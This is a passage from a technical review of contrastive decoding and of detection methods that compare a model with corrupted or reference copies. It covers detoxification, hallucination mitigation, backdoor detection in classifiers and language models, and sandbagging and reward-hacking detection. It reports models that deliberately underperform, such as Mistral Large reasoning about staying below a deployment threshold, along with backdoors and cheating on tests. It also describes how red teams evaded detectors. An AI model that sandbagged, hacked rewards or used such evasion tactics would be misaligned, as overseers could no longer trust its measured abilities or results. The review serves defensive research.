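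Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, made the toxic copy much smaller. Their copy is the main model itself with 100 "virtual tokens" in front of the prompt. Training on toxic comments adjusts only those tokens, and the method needs no non-toxic data. It subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

p + α(p − p−)

The program sets negative results to zero. With α = 5, the value used in the paper, this removes any token whose probability under the toxic copy is more than 1.2 times its probability under the main model. In the example above, it would remove "her".

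On the same benchmark, this method reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.254 and a perplexity of 27.5, compared with 0.314 and 32.4 for DExperts. It worked best when the two copies shared an underlying model, and less well as the difference in their sizes grew. Reversing the sign of the subtraction steers a model towards the unwanted behaviour, so the method can also make a safe model less safe.

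Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use the toxic copy before the main model runs. They have a language model rewrite hateful statements to make them harmless. During the rewriting, they lower that model's logits for the words a small toxic copy favors most. Other models then train on the rewritten text and need no correction when they write.

GPT2-XL trained this way gave at least one toxic continuation for 18% of prompts, compared with 54% for the untreated model and 48% for DExperts. These figures cover the categories of hate that the toxic copy had seen in training. Rewriting with the instruction alone gave 48%, adding the toxic copy lowered this to 26%, and the full version, which also chose among several rewrites, reached 18%. However, the trained model's output had about half as many distinct three-word sequences, and perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5. A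 toxic copy with 0.5 billion parameters had almost no effect on the rewriting when the main model had 7 billion.

DExperts did much worse here than in its original test, where the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. Shao and colleagues used a different classifier and prompts about particular social groups, so the two results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that a developer shouldn't expect the same gain on new kinds of toxic text.

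### The plausibility cut-off

Contrastive decoding doesn't require a deliberately bad copy. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtracted a small language model from a large one of the same family, because small models are more prone to repetition and incoherence. Their score for a candidate token is

log p_large(token) − log p_small(token)

and they search for the continuation with the highest total. Many later methods use the weighted form (1 + α)z − αz_bad, which is also the formula for DExperts with only the corrupted twin.

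Subtraction alone can favour absurd words. In one example where "1961" was the right continuation, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are tiny, but their ratio is so large that "NetMessage" got the highest score. Subtraction can also penalise words that are obviously right. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference was almost zero and worse continuations scored higher.

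Li and colleagues solved both problems with a plausibility cut-off, which keeps a token only if

p_large(token) ≥ 0.1 · p_large(most likely token)

The program applies the subtraction only to tokens that pass the threshold. "NetMessage" fails, and after "unic" only "orn" remains. In the worked DExperts step, the threshold would be 5.7%, so all three words would stay. DExperts has a similar safeguard, which keeps the main model's most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%.

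The cut-off limits what any bad copy can prevent. If the main model gives a harmful token a probability above 91%, the other tokens share less than 9%. None of them can reach a tenth of the top token's probability, so the program must choose the harmful one. The safeguard in DExperts has the same effect at 90%. Steering can help only where the main model already gives some acceptable token a reasonable chance. If the model is almost certain to write something harmful, a defender would need a stronger measure, such as replacing suspicious tokens with a reference model's.

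### Copies that make things up

Researchers have used the same subtraction to make models more truthful. A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent statements that are false or that its source material doesn't support. In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy on 10,000 false answers and subtracted the copy's log-probabilities from the original's. They call this Induce-then-Contrast Decoding.

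They tested it with Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The test supplies true and false answers, and the model only scores them. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the best true answer outscores every false one. MC2 is the share of probability that goes to true answers, and MC3 is the percentage of true answers that outscore every false one.

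| What they subtracted | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| The same model with a prompt asking for false information | 37.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 |
| The base model, from before chat training | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |
| A copy fine-tuned on false answers | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |

Subtracting the copy fine-tuned to give false answers produced the largest gains, but subtracting the ordinary base model, which had no such training, achieved almost half of the improvement on MC1 and MC3. Training on false answers therefore accounts for only part of the gain, and whatever chat training adds also seems to help on this test. Subtracting a weaker model doesn't always help, though, since subtracting the 7B chat model from the 13B chat model lowered MC1 from 37.8 to 28.2.

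The benefit was smaller when the model had to write its own text. Zhang and colleagues found that the percentage of correct facts in short biographies rose from 63.8 to 66.3. GPT-4 compared biographies of 80 people and judged the new version more factual for 32, less factual for 17 and equally factual for 31. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, going from 46.4 to 46.0.

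Guo and colleagues extend the approach in their 2026 method, DHI, which trains the bad copy on correct sentences with less weight on the factual tokens. They report an average of 53.2 over the three TruthfulQA scores, compared with 50.5 for Induce-then-Contrast and 40.1 for ordinary greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The lead over Induce-then-Contrast is uncertain because they list that method's MC1 score as 40.5, while Zhang and colleagues reported 46.3 and a three-score average of 52.2. On biographies, DHI reached 68.1.

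Another DHI result casts doubt on whether the copy needs to be trained towards falsehood. The average score was already 49.8 with the training parameter α at zero, and it peaked at α = 0.05. Guo and colleagues describe zero as the setting with no penalty on correct facts, but in their printed formula it removes the facts from the training signal. Neither version pushes the copy towards false answers, yet subtracting the copy produced 9.7 of the 13.1 points that DHI gained over greedy decoding.

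*HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes a hallucinating copy without fine-tuning. A transformer contains many attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. HICD picks heads that matter for answering a particular kind of question and makes them weight all earlier tokens equally, so the copy can no longer concentrate on the relevant part of the text.

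This helped most on tasks that depend on reading the context. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, LLaMA-7B improved from 77.6% to 84.2%. Switching the heads off entirely, or using a prompt to induce false answers, gave only about 80%. The results on facts were mixed. With LLaMA2-7B, true answers got more probability overall (MC2 rose from 43.3 to 51.3), but the best one ranked first less often (MC1 fell from 28.5 to 24.0).

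Part of HICD's advantage comes from tailoring it to each task. Jiang and colleagues choose the heads using labelled right and wrong answers from the same task, and tune the number of heads for each dataset. With heads chosen from other tasks, accuracy on HellaSwag was between 80.4% and 83.4%, still above the original model's. Related methods create the errors differently. *NDAD* masks important attention heads, while *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* builds a factually weaker model from especially difficult false examples.

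### Does the subtraction target errors?

A better score doesn't prove that the subtraction removes errors in particular. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues directly tested whether it does in models that take both images and text. They examined three methods that each subtract a corrupted run of the same model. In Visual Contrastive Decoding, the corrupted run gets a noisy image. In Instruction Contrastive Decoding, it gets the original image with a misleading prompt. (Papers use "ICD" for both this method and Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, which is a different method.) In Self-Introspective Decoding, it gets the original inputs but keeps only the least informative parts of the image after the first few layers.

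The researchers asked LLaVA-v1.5-7B 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture, and it was there in half of them. They then took the questions that the model had answered with "yes". About 260 of these answers were hallucinations, and 3,453 were correct. For each question they calculated

shift = (logit of "yes" − logit of "no") in the normal run − the same difference in the corrupted run

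Contrastive decoding adds this shift to the model's original preference for "yes". If the method targets hallucinations, the shift should lower that preference when the object is absent and leave correct answers unchanged. The AUROC here is the probability that the shift pushes a random hallucination away from "yes" more strongly than it pushes a random correct answer.

| Method | AUROC | Average shift, object absent | Average shift, object present |
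|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

Visual Contrastive Decoding was indistinguishable from guessing, and it pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes". Instruction Contrastive Decoding pushed in the right direction on average, but its shift of −0.17 would rarely change an answer because the median preference for "yes" was 3.16. Self-Introspective Decoding pushed both hallucinations and correct answers towards "yes", and it pushed the correct answers harder.

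Bendre and colleagues attribute this to information that the normal and corrupted runs share. They trained simple classifiers to detect from the model's activations whether the object was present. These still worked on the corrupted runs, with AUROCs of 0.940 for the misleading instruction and 0.777 for the noisy image. Subtracting one run from the other therefore cancels much of the information that a selective correction would need.

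The test could have detected selectivity, since an artificial shift that the researchers built from a classifier's estimate of whether the object was present had an AUROC of about 0.885. They also replaced the shift with one constant for all 9,000 questions. A constant contains no information about any image and can only make the model answer "yes" more or less often. The best constant still gave 86.9% accuracy, ahead of greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods (at most 85.9%). The researchers chose that constant using the test questions themselves, which gives it an advantage, but replacing each method's shifts with their average also improved two of the three methods. Visual Contrastive Decoding, for example, went from 85.0% to 86.5%.

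The evidence against Self-Introspective Decoding is weaker. Its AUROC of 0.691 is well above chance, and a tester might be able to use that information by subtracting a constant from the shift, so that the average hallucination moved towards "no". Hallucinations make up only 7% of the "yes" answers, which limits how much of the variation in the shift they can explain. Bendre and colleagues dismiss the relationship partly because that share is less than 3%. If the shifts in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, hallucination would explain only about 16% of the variation even at an AUROC of 0.885.

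### Greedy decoding and random noise

The study also had three models describe 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an object not in the picture. All the methods except plain sampling and greedy decoding use the standard plausibility cut-off of 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
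| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off and no subtraction | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. The cut-off brings sampling closer to greedy decoding by removing unlikely tokens, and on two of the models it did better without the subtraction. The exception is Self-Introspective Decoding on LLaVA, where adding the subtraction improved on the cut-off alone by 1.6 points but still fell short of greedy decoding.

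On LLaVA, Bendre and colleagues then replaced the subtraction with random Gaussian noise of the same average size and spread, and kept the cut-off. The error rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4% for Visual Contrastive Decoding and from 51.8% to 51.5% for Self-Introspective Decoding. The noise contained no information about the picture, so these methods' corrections were no more useful than random ones.

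They also checked which words the subtraction boosted. Among the object words that the models actually wrote, every method boosted hallucinated objects more often than it suppressed them. This count is somewhat skewed, because boosted words are more likely to end up in the text. A better comparison covers the ten most likely candidates at every step, whether or not the model chose them. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, the subtraction moved most real and most hallucinated candidate objects in the same direction. Self-Introspective Decoding on LLaVA was again the clear exception, boosting 58.7% of real objects and suppressing 61.2% of hallucinated ones.

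### How far the objection reaches

All three methods in the study corrupt the input or the calculation and leave the weights unchanged. A copy fine-tuned on toxic comments or false answers has learned something the original has not, so its disagreement with the original could be more selective, but the study doesn't test this. Its analysis of yes-or-no answers also covers only one model and one benchmark, and its count of errors in descriptions covers only 80 kinds of object.

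A shift towards the most likely words, as in greedy decoding, doesn't explain why DExperts produced less toxic text. Liu and colleagues sampled from plain GPT-2 with the same 90% cut-off as DExperts, so the cut-off can't account for the difference. Perplexity also rose, whereas such a shift would normally lower it. The drop in toxicity must come from the twins, although some of it may reflect a change of topic or style.

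Induce-then-Contrast and DHI also beat greedy decoding on TruthfulQA, where the model scores ready-made answers without sampling. But it's unclear what the bad copy contributes, because subtracting an ordinary base model gave a large part of the gain in one study, and a copy that wasn't pushed towards falsehood gave most of it in the other. HICD is closer to the methods that Bendre and colleagues criticise, because it disrupts the model's computation without changing its weights. Its results on multiple-choice questions can't come from greedier sampling, but they don't show that the correction is selective.

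A direct test would repeat the measurement with fine-tuned copies. Researchers could check whether the correction lowers the scores of harmful or false candidates more than those of acceptable ones, and compare it with a constant and with random noise. They could also subtract a matched control copy trained on correct answers to the same questions. If that helped as much as subtracting the copy trained on false answers, the falsehoods would not have caused the improvement.

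## Can a corrupted or damaged copy expose behaviour a model hides?

Developers who steer a model with a toxic copy know the copy's fault because they put it there, but someone who downloads a model from a stranger doesn't know whether it has a fault. It may contain a backdoor or deliberately do badly on safety tests, and ordinary testing can easily miss both. A tester can, however, damage a copy of the model and compare it with the original. If the damage affects normal and hidden behaviour differently, the comparison may show that something was hidden.

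### Destroying everything except the backdoor

BaDExpert, a method by Xie and colleagues for image classifiers, fine-tunes a copy of the suspect classifier on wrongly labelled images to make a corrupted twin. The main experiments used 2,000 images without triggers, and a low learning rate so that each step changed the weights only slightly. For each new image, the defender checks the corrupted twin's confidence in the label that the suspect classifier chose, and rejects the image if that confidence is high.

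After the fine-tuning, the copy gets most ordinary images wrong but still tends to give the attacker's label when an image contains the trigger. A plausible reason is that none of the fine-tuning images contains the trigger, so the fine-tuning does little to change the copy's response to it. Xie and colleagues observed this behaviour across many attacks, datasets and network designs, but they don't prove that it must happen.

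In DExperts, disagreement with the toxic copy is the warning sign, because the copy has more of the fault than the main model. Here the suspect classifier and its corrupted copy share the fault but differ in their normal skill, so agreement is the warning sign.

In practice the corrupted twin keeps some normal skill and sometimes agrees about ordinary images too, so the defender also consults the clean twin, which learned from the right labels. If ỹ is the suspect classifier's label for image x, the score is

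score(x) = p+(ỹ|x) / p−(ỹ|x)

and the defender rejects the image if the score is at or below a threshold. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Image | Suspect's label | Clean twin's confidence in that label | Corrupted twin's confidence in it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | Cat | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 |
| Cat with a trigger | Dog | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The logarithm of the score is −D, so a high D indicates danger as usual. The sign flips only when the defender compares the corrupted twin with the suspect classifier. Xie and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, assuming that both twins' confidences are accurate probabilities. They don't expect this assumption to hold exactly, and they adjust the rule slightly in practice.

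They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with twelve ways of planting a backdoor. The last two columns show how often the model gave a triggered image the attacker's label.

| Attack | Type | AUROC | Success without defence | Success with BaDExpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Same trigger on every image | 1.000 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Blend | Same trigger on every image | 0.992 | 91.9% | 11.4% |
| Trojan | Same trigger on every image | 0.992 | 99.9% | 8.4% |
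| CL | Poisoned images keep their correct labels | 0.990 | 99.9% | 10.6% |
| SIG | Poisoned images keep their correct labels | 0.998 | 82.7% | 1.6% |
| Dynamic | Trigger varies with the image | 0.991 | 99.1% | 16.3% |
| ISSBA | Trigger varies with the image | 0.961 | 99.9% | 1.1% |
| WaNet | Trigger varies with the image | 0.997 | 93.7% | 2.0% |
| BPP | Trigger varies with the image | 1.000 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
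| FT | Added to a finished model | 0.996 | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| TrojanNN | Added to a finished model | 0.993 | 100.0% | 7.0% |
| SRA | Added to a finished model | 1.000 | 99.9% | 0.4% |

BaDExpert's average AUROC was 0.990, compared with 0.835 for the best competing detector. Against the WaNet attack, it caught more than 97% of triggered images with a false-positive rate below 1%. Average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.2% to 92.3% when every wrongly rejected image was counted as an error.

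AUROC doesn't predict which attacks get through. ISSBA has the lowest AUROC but succeeds only 1.1% of the time, while Dynamic succeeds 16.3% of the time with an AUROC of 0.991. AUROC summarises detection across all thresholds, but a defender has to choose one. Xie and colleagues also calculated AUROC on a noisier set of images than they used for the success rates.

The corrupted twin is most useful when clean images are scarce. Against the Blend attack, each twin alone had an AUROC of roughly 0.95 or more when the defender had over 1,000 clean images, and the two together usually exceeded 0.98. With fewer images, the clean twin's AUROC fell below 0.90, while the corrupted twin's stayed near 0.95.

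An attacker who knows about BaDExpert can try to make the backdoor depend on the normal skill. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger shifts each image's label to the previous class instead of to one fixed class. The classifier has to recognise a cat before it can give the wrong label for a cat, so destroying the skill should damage the backdoor as well. BaDExpert's AUROC was still 0.955 against this attack, and it was 0.923 for "natural" backdoors, which are patterns a classifier picks up from ordinary data without any attacker.

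The most effective attack lowered the AUROC to 0.870. It used a different trigger at test time from the one in training, and the researchers optimised this new trigger to affect the corrupted twin as little as possible. The new trigger was also less reliable, fooling the undefended classifier only 73.5% of the time.

### Replacing suspicious tokens

A backdoored language model can express what the attacker wants in endless ways, so the defender has no single label to check. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, check each token instead. They don't train a corrupted twin, but compare the suspect model with a reference model. For every token that the suspect model proposes, the program calculates

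s = p_suspect(token | earlier tokens) / p_reference(token | earlier tokens)

If s is 20 or more, the program replaces the token with the reference model's choice, and the suspect model continues from there. Since log 20 is about 3, this is a threshold of about D = 3 on a single token.

The reference model can be weaker than the suspect model, as long as both use the same token vocabulary. Li and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples. They tested CleanGen on five published attacks, which made models favour a brand, slant their opinions, insert code or produce harmful text. CleanGen reduced the attacks' success rates on triggered prompts from 20–77% to 0–3%. It replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in answers to ordinary questions, barely changed the models' helpfulness scores and made generation about 30% slower.

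However, the threshold prevents CleanGen from ever replacing a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 5%. A probability can't exceed 1, so s can't reach 20 for such a token.

### Why two later tests disagree

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests CleanGen against two kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B. One makes the model insult the user with "You are stupid!", and the other makes it refuse a harmless request, apologising that it can't follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts on which each attack succeeded.

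| Trigger | Insult, no defence | Insult, CleanGen | Refusal, no defence | Refusal, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" anywhere in the prompt | 65.0 | 0 | 94.5 | 11.0 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" at the start | 13.8 | 0 | 99.0 | 67.0 |
| "Current year: 2024" at the start | 5.1 | 0 | 54.9 | 45.5 |
| Any one of these phrases | 18.6 | 0 | 89.9 | 55.5 |
| All three phrases together | 63.3 | 0 | 82.2 | 53.5 |

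The 5% limit probably explains much of the difference. Hardly any reference model would begin an answer with an insult, but chat models learn to refuse some requests, so a reference model might well give the opening of an apology a probability above 5%. Once that opening is in the text, both models assign high probability to the rest of the apology, and the ratio stays near 1. Min and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their own method, CROW, fine-tunes the suspect model on 100 clean examples and needs no reference model. It reduced refusals to below 3% for four of the five triggers and to 19.6% for "BadMagic", though its answers were less helpful than CleanGen's.

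A more recent test had a much better result. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the emotional tone of a request, such as anger, rather than to a fixed word or phrase. On Llama 2 it succeeded 99.6% of the time. A filter that deletes improbable words from the prompt barely affected it, and after further training on clean data it still succeeded 94.1% of the time. CleanGen reduced the success rate to 0%, and did the same for two older attacks that had succeeded 90.0% and 98.8% of the time. CleanGen examines the model's output, so it doesn't matter how diffuse the trigger is.

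The test suited CleanGen, however, because CleanGen's reference model was a clean one fine-tuned for the same task. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to defenders who have such a model and can see token probabilities. Those defenders could simply use the clean model instead of the suspect one, unless the suspect one was more capable. The test also counted an attack as successful only if the whole answer closely matched the attacker's target, so some attacks counted as failures may have partly worked.

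CleanGen also fails if the reference shares the suspect's fault, because the ratio then stays near 1. Li and colleagues report that CleanGen still works if the reference has a backdoor from a different attacker. This condition is hard to verify because many public models share training data or descend from the same base model.

Liu and colleagues describe ICLScan, a 2025 detector that doesn't need a reference because it corrupts the suspect model's input. It uses examples in the prompt to plant a new trigger and measures how often this works, on the theory that a model with one backdoor is more susceptible to another. The tester doesn't need access to the weights.

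### Adding noise to find hidden ability

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* adds random noise to a model's weights to break the hidden behaviour while leaving the normal skill intact. The noise should lower the score of a model that is already doing its best. If the model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, the noise may disrupt whatever is keeping the score down before it ruins the ability, in which case the score rises.

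The researchers measure this with an improvement ratio:

φ = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

They run five trials with fresh random noise, test 100 noise strengths in each, and keep the best result overall. Because this is the best of about 500 attempts, even an honest model can score slightly above 1 by luck. The honest models' ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14.

The study covers three kinds of sandbagging. Some models were prompted to answer incorrectly. Others were password-locked: their developers had fine-tuned them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In the third case, the researchers told Mistral Large to do its best but had it read a developer's note saying that a high mathematics score would prevent its deployment. The table shows six results, including the smallest and largest ratios for sandbagging models.

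| Model | Test | Cause of sandbagging | φ when honest | φ when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | School mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
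| Mistral Large | School mathematics | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The sandbagging version had the higher ratio in every combination of model and test. A simple classifier using only the ratio identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy in models it had not been trained on. On 30 problems, Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 100% in two of the noisy copies. Without noise, the model had written that it would answer incorrectly to stay below the deployment threshold. The written reasoning of the two noisy copies no longer mentioned the note.

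A high ratio doesn't always mean that an ability has returned. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 is possible only if its accuracy without noise was below 10%, whereas guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. Its prompt asked for wrong answers, so noise that only replaced deliberate errors with random guesses would have multiplied its score by more than 2.5. Guessing can't explain the mathematics results, because those questions have no options to choose from.

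Slight sandbagging is also hard to detect this way. A model that can score 60% but scores only 50% would have a ratio of 1.2 if the noise restored its full ability, close to the highest ratio among the honest models.

### The auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods against people trying to defeat them. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the harmless ones odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team had to identify which models sandbagged and on which tests. It could compare the models with a trusted reference, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model sandbagged, before and after the team was allowed to train the models.

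| Model | How the red team made it | Sandbagging? | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama-3.3-70B, imitating the reference on many tasks unless it gets a password | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama-3.3-70B, imitating the reference only on hacking puzzles, with many double negatives | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Devstral-Small, with many double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
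| Maple | Mistral Large, sometimes switching language | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | The reference itself, with extra layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, after 160 person-hours, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. The blue team even concluded that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. (The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the percentages probably overstate the team's confidence.)

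Cedar shows how a sandbagging model can defeat a comparison with a reference model. The red team trained it to match the reference's full probability distribution, so its mistakes looked like those of an honest, weaker model. An auditor who found little difference between the two would have been falsely reassured.

The blue team made the opposite mistake with Yew, finding its behaviour suspicious even though it computes the same function as the reference. Yew's extra layers made it look like a larger model, so the team expected it to perform better and read its ordinary errors as deliberate. Comparing Yew's token probabilities with the reference's would have given D = 0 on every text, but the rules forbade the blue team from trying to work out which model each tested model came from.

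Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection only after the game, when they already knew which models sandbagged. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.038 (0.076) where it did not. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlap heavily. If both were normally distributed, the AUROC would be only about 0.66. Noise also raised Cedar's scores when the researchers supplied the password, often by nearly as much as without it. They concluded that the method can't reliably tell a sandbagging model from an honest one that could do better.

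Taylor and colleagues had seen ratios of about 2 in models prompted to sandbag. But the 2024 study found ratios of 3.12 and 5.00 in password-locked models, so the difference between prompting and training can't be the whole explanation. One likely factor is that Cedar and Oak had less room to improve. A ratio of 5 requires a starting accuracy of 20% or less, but Cedar was imitating a fairly competent model, and Oak was only 13 percentage points worse without its password. The games also used harder tests, and the 2024 study had warned that noise might damage more demanding abilities too quickly for the method to work.

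Improving a copy worked better than damaging it. In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned copies of the models on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether their scores jumped. Cedar improved greatly across several tests, which exposed it. The team now had two of the five models right, Cedar and Maple, but had changed its mind about Oak. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking puzzle, and training it on other tasks had not helped. Taylor and colleagues later found that training Oak on one solved puzzle would have raised its score on such puzzles by about 35 percentage points.

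Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, and the trusted reference gained 10 on a reasoning test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training mainly for removing sandbagging before measuring what a model can do.

### What each method assumes about the hidden behaviour

Each method relies on some difference between the hidden behaviour and the rest of the model.

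| Method | Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| BaDExpert | The backdoor can survive when the model loses its normal skill | A trigger designed to have little effect on the corrupted twin; to a lesser extent, a backdoor that depends on the normal skill |
| CleanGen | The attacker's text contains tokens that the reference finds very improbable | A reference with the same fault, or a target behaviour that is normal for the reference |
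| Noise injection | Whatever holds the score down is more fragile than the ability | Sandbagging that is as robust as the ability, or too slight to stand out |
| Training on one correct answer | The ability is intact and easy to restore | Sandbagging on a task for which the tester has no correct answer; honest models that also improve |

Whether the assumption behind noise injection holds probably depends on how a model underperforms. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama-3-8B 2,000 questions with ten options each and told it to do badly. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and it chose option E about half the time. When Cacioli reordered the options, the model still favoured E. It was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was E, and 4.3% of the time when it was A. The model seems to have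 favoured the middle of the list rather than working out the right answer and avoiding it.

Noise could plausibly disrupt a habit like that, but Cacioli did not test this, and the two other models in the study largely ignored the instruction. Cedar learned in training to imitate a weaker model in detail, even on tasks it had never practised, and noise did little to expose the imitation. Good results on models that were told to fail are therefore weak evidence that noise would expose a model trained to fail.

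## Can a model trained to cheat reveal reward hacking?

Sandbagging lowers a model's score, whereas reward hacking raises it, so a model that cheats can look like one that has improved. A coding model that has learned to cheat on its tests gets the same score as one that has learned to write better code. To tell them apart, researchers have compared the suspect model with a version they trust, a copy trained to cheat, and copies given false information about how their work is graded.

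### What would a trusted policy have done?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied agents in simulators rather than language models. In one simulator, an agent drives some of the cars on a highway and is supposed to keep commutes short, but its reward measures average speed. Small networks learned to merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Average speed then rose because the cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, even though the passengers in the stopped car made no progress. The switch came suddenly as the networks grew, so it was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

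A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Pan and colleagues give their detector a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, calculates what the trusted policy would have done in the same situation. This gives two probability distributions over actions, P for the unknown policy and Q for the trusted one. The detector measures the distance between them in one of two ways:

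JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Hellinger(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and KL is defined as before. Suppose a car can only merge or stop. If the trusted policy merges 90% of the time and the unknown policy merges 10% of the time, the JSD is 0.37 (its maximum is 0.69) and the Hellinger distance is 0.40 (its maximum is 1). The detector scores the whole run by the mean or range of these distances.

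Pan and colleagues tested this on five sets of policies, four of them from traffic simulators. In the fifth, an agent set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, and its reward ignored the political backlash against strict rules. The last three columns give the AUROC.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean JSD | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
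| Merging, goals weighted wrongly | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| COVID rules, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector's AUROC fell below 0.60 on at least one task. The sets are also small. With seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, there are only 21 pairs, so one reversed pair changes the AUROC by almost 5 points. The range may have worked better on the COVID task because the policies differed mostly at the start of an outbreak, and averaging over 200 days would dilute that difference.

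Both distances are also symmetric, so the scores in the example would still be 0.37 and 0.40 if the trusted policy stopped and the unknown one merged. A policy that had become better than the trusted one could therefore trigger a false alarm. A copy trained to cheat can help show whether a difference is a move toward cheating, because the tester knows what that copy learned to do.

Comparison can help even without a second model. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) also treats hacks as anomalies, but it compares transcripts rather than models. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 synthetic coding sessions, 249 of them honest, and covers 54 kinds of hack. GPT-5.2's F1 score for detecting hacks was 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it saw them side by side. An F1 score is high only if a judge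 finds most hacks and raises few false alarms. Judges also identified the kind of hack more accurately when most sessions in the group were honest, so this approach would probably help least with a model that cheats nearly all the time.

### Borrowing a cheating copy's reasoning

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI used a cheating copy to look for early signs of reward hacking while actual hacks were still rare. Each test problem requires a piece of code and has two automatic checkers, one secure and one with a planted flaw. For example, one flawed checker skips all its tests if the code contains a certain phrase. Code that passes the flawed checker but fails the secure one counts as an exploit. Each problem also includes a hint about the flaw, often disguised as a log or a specification.

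EleutherAI had hoped to study reinforcement learning, but its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The researchers therefore fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, a model with public weights, on examples of exploits and saved checkpoints along the way. They tested this subject model on kinds of exploit it had not seen in training. At the first checkpoint, it produced two exploits in about 10,000 attempts.

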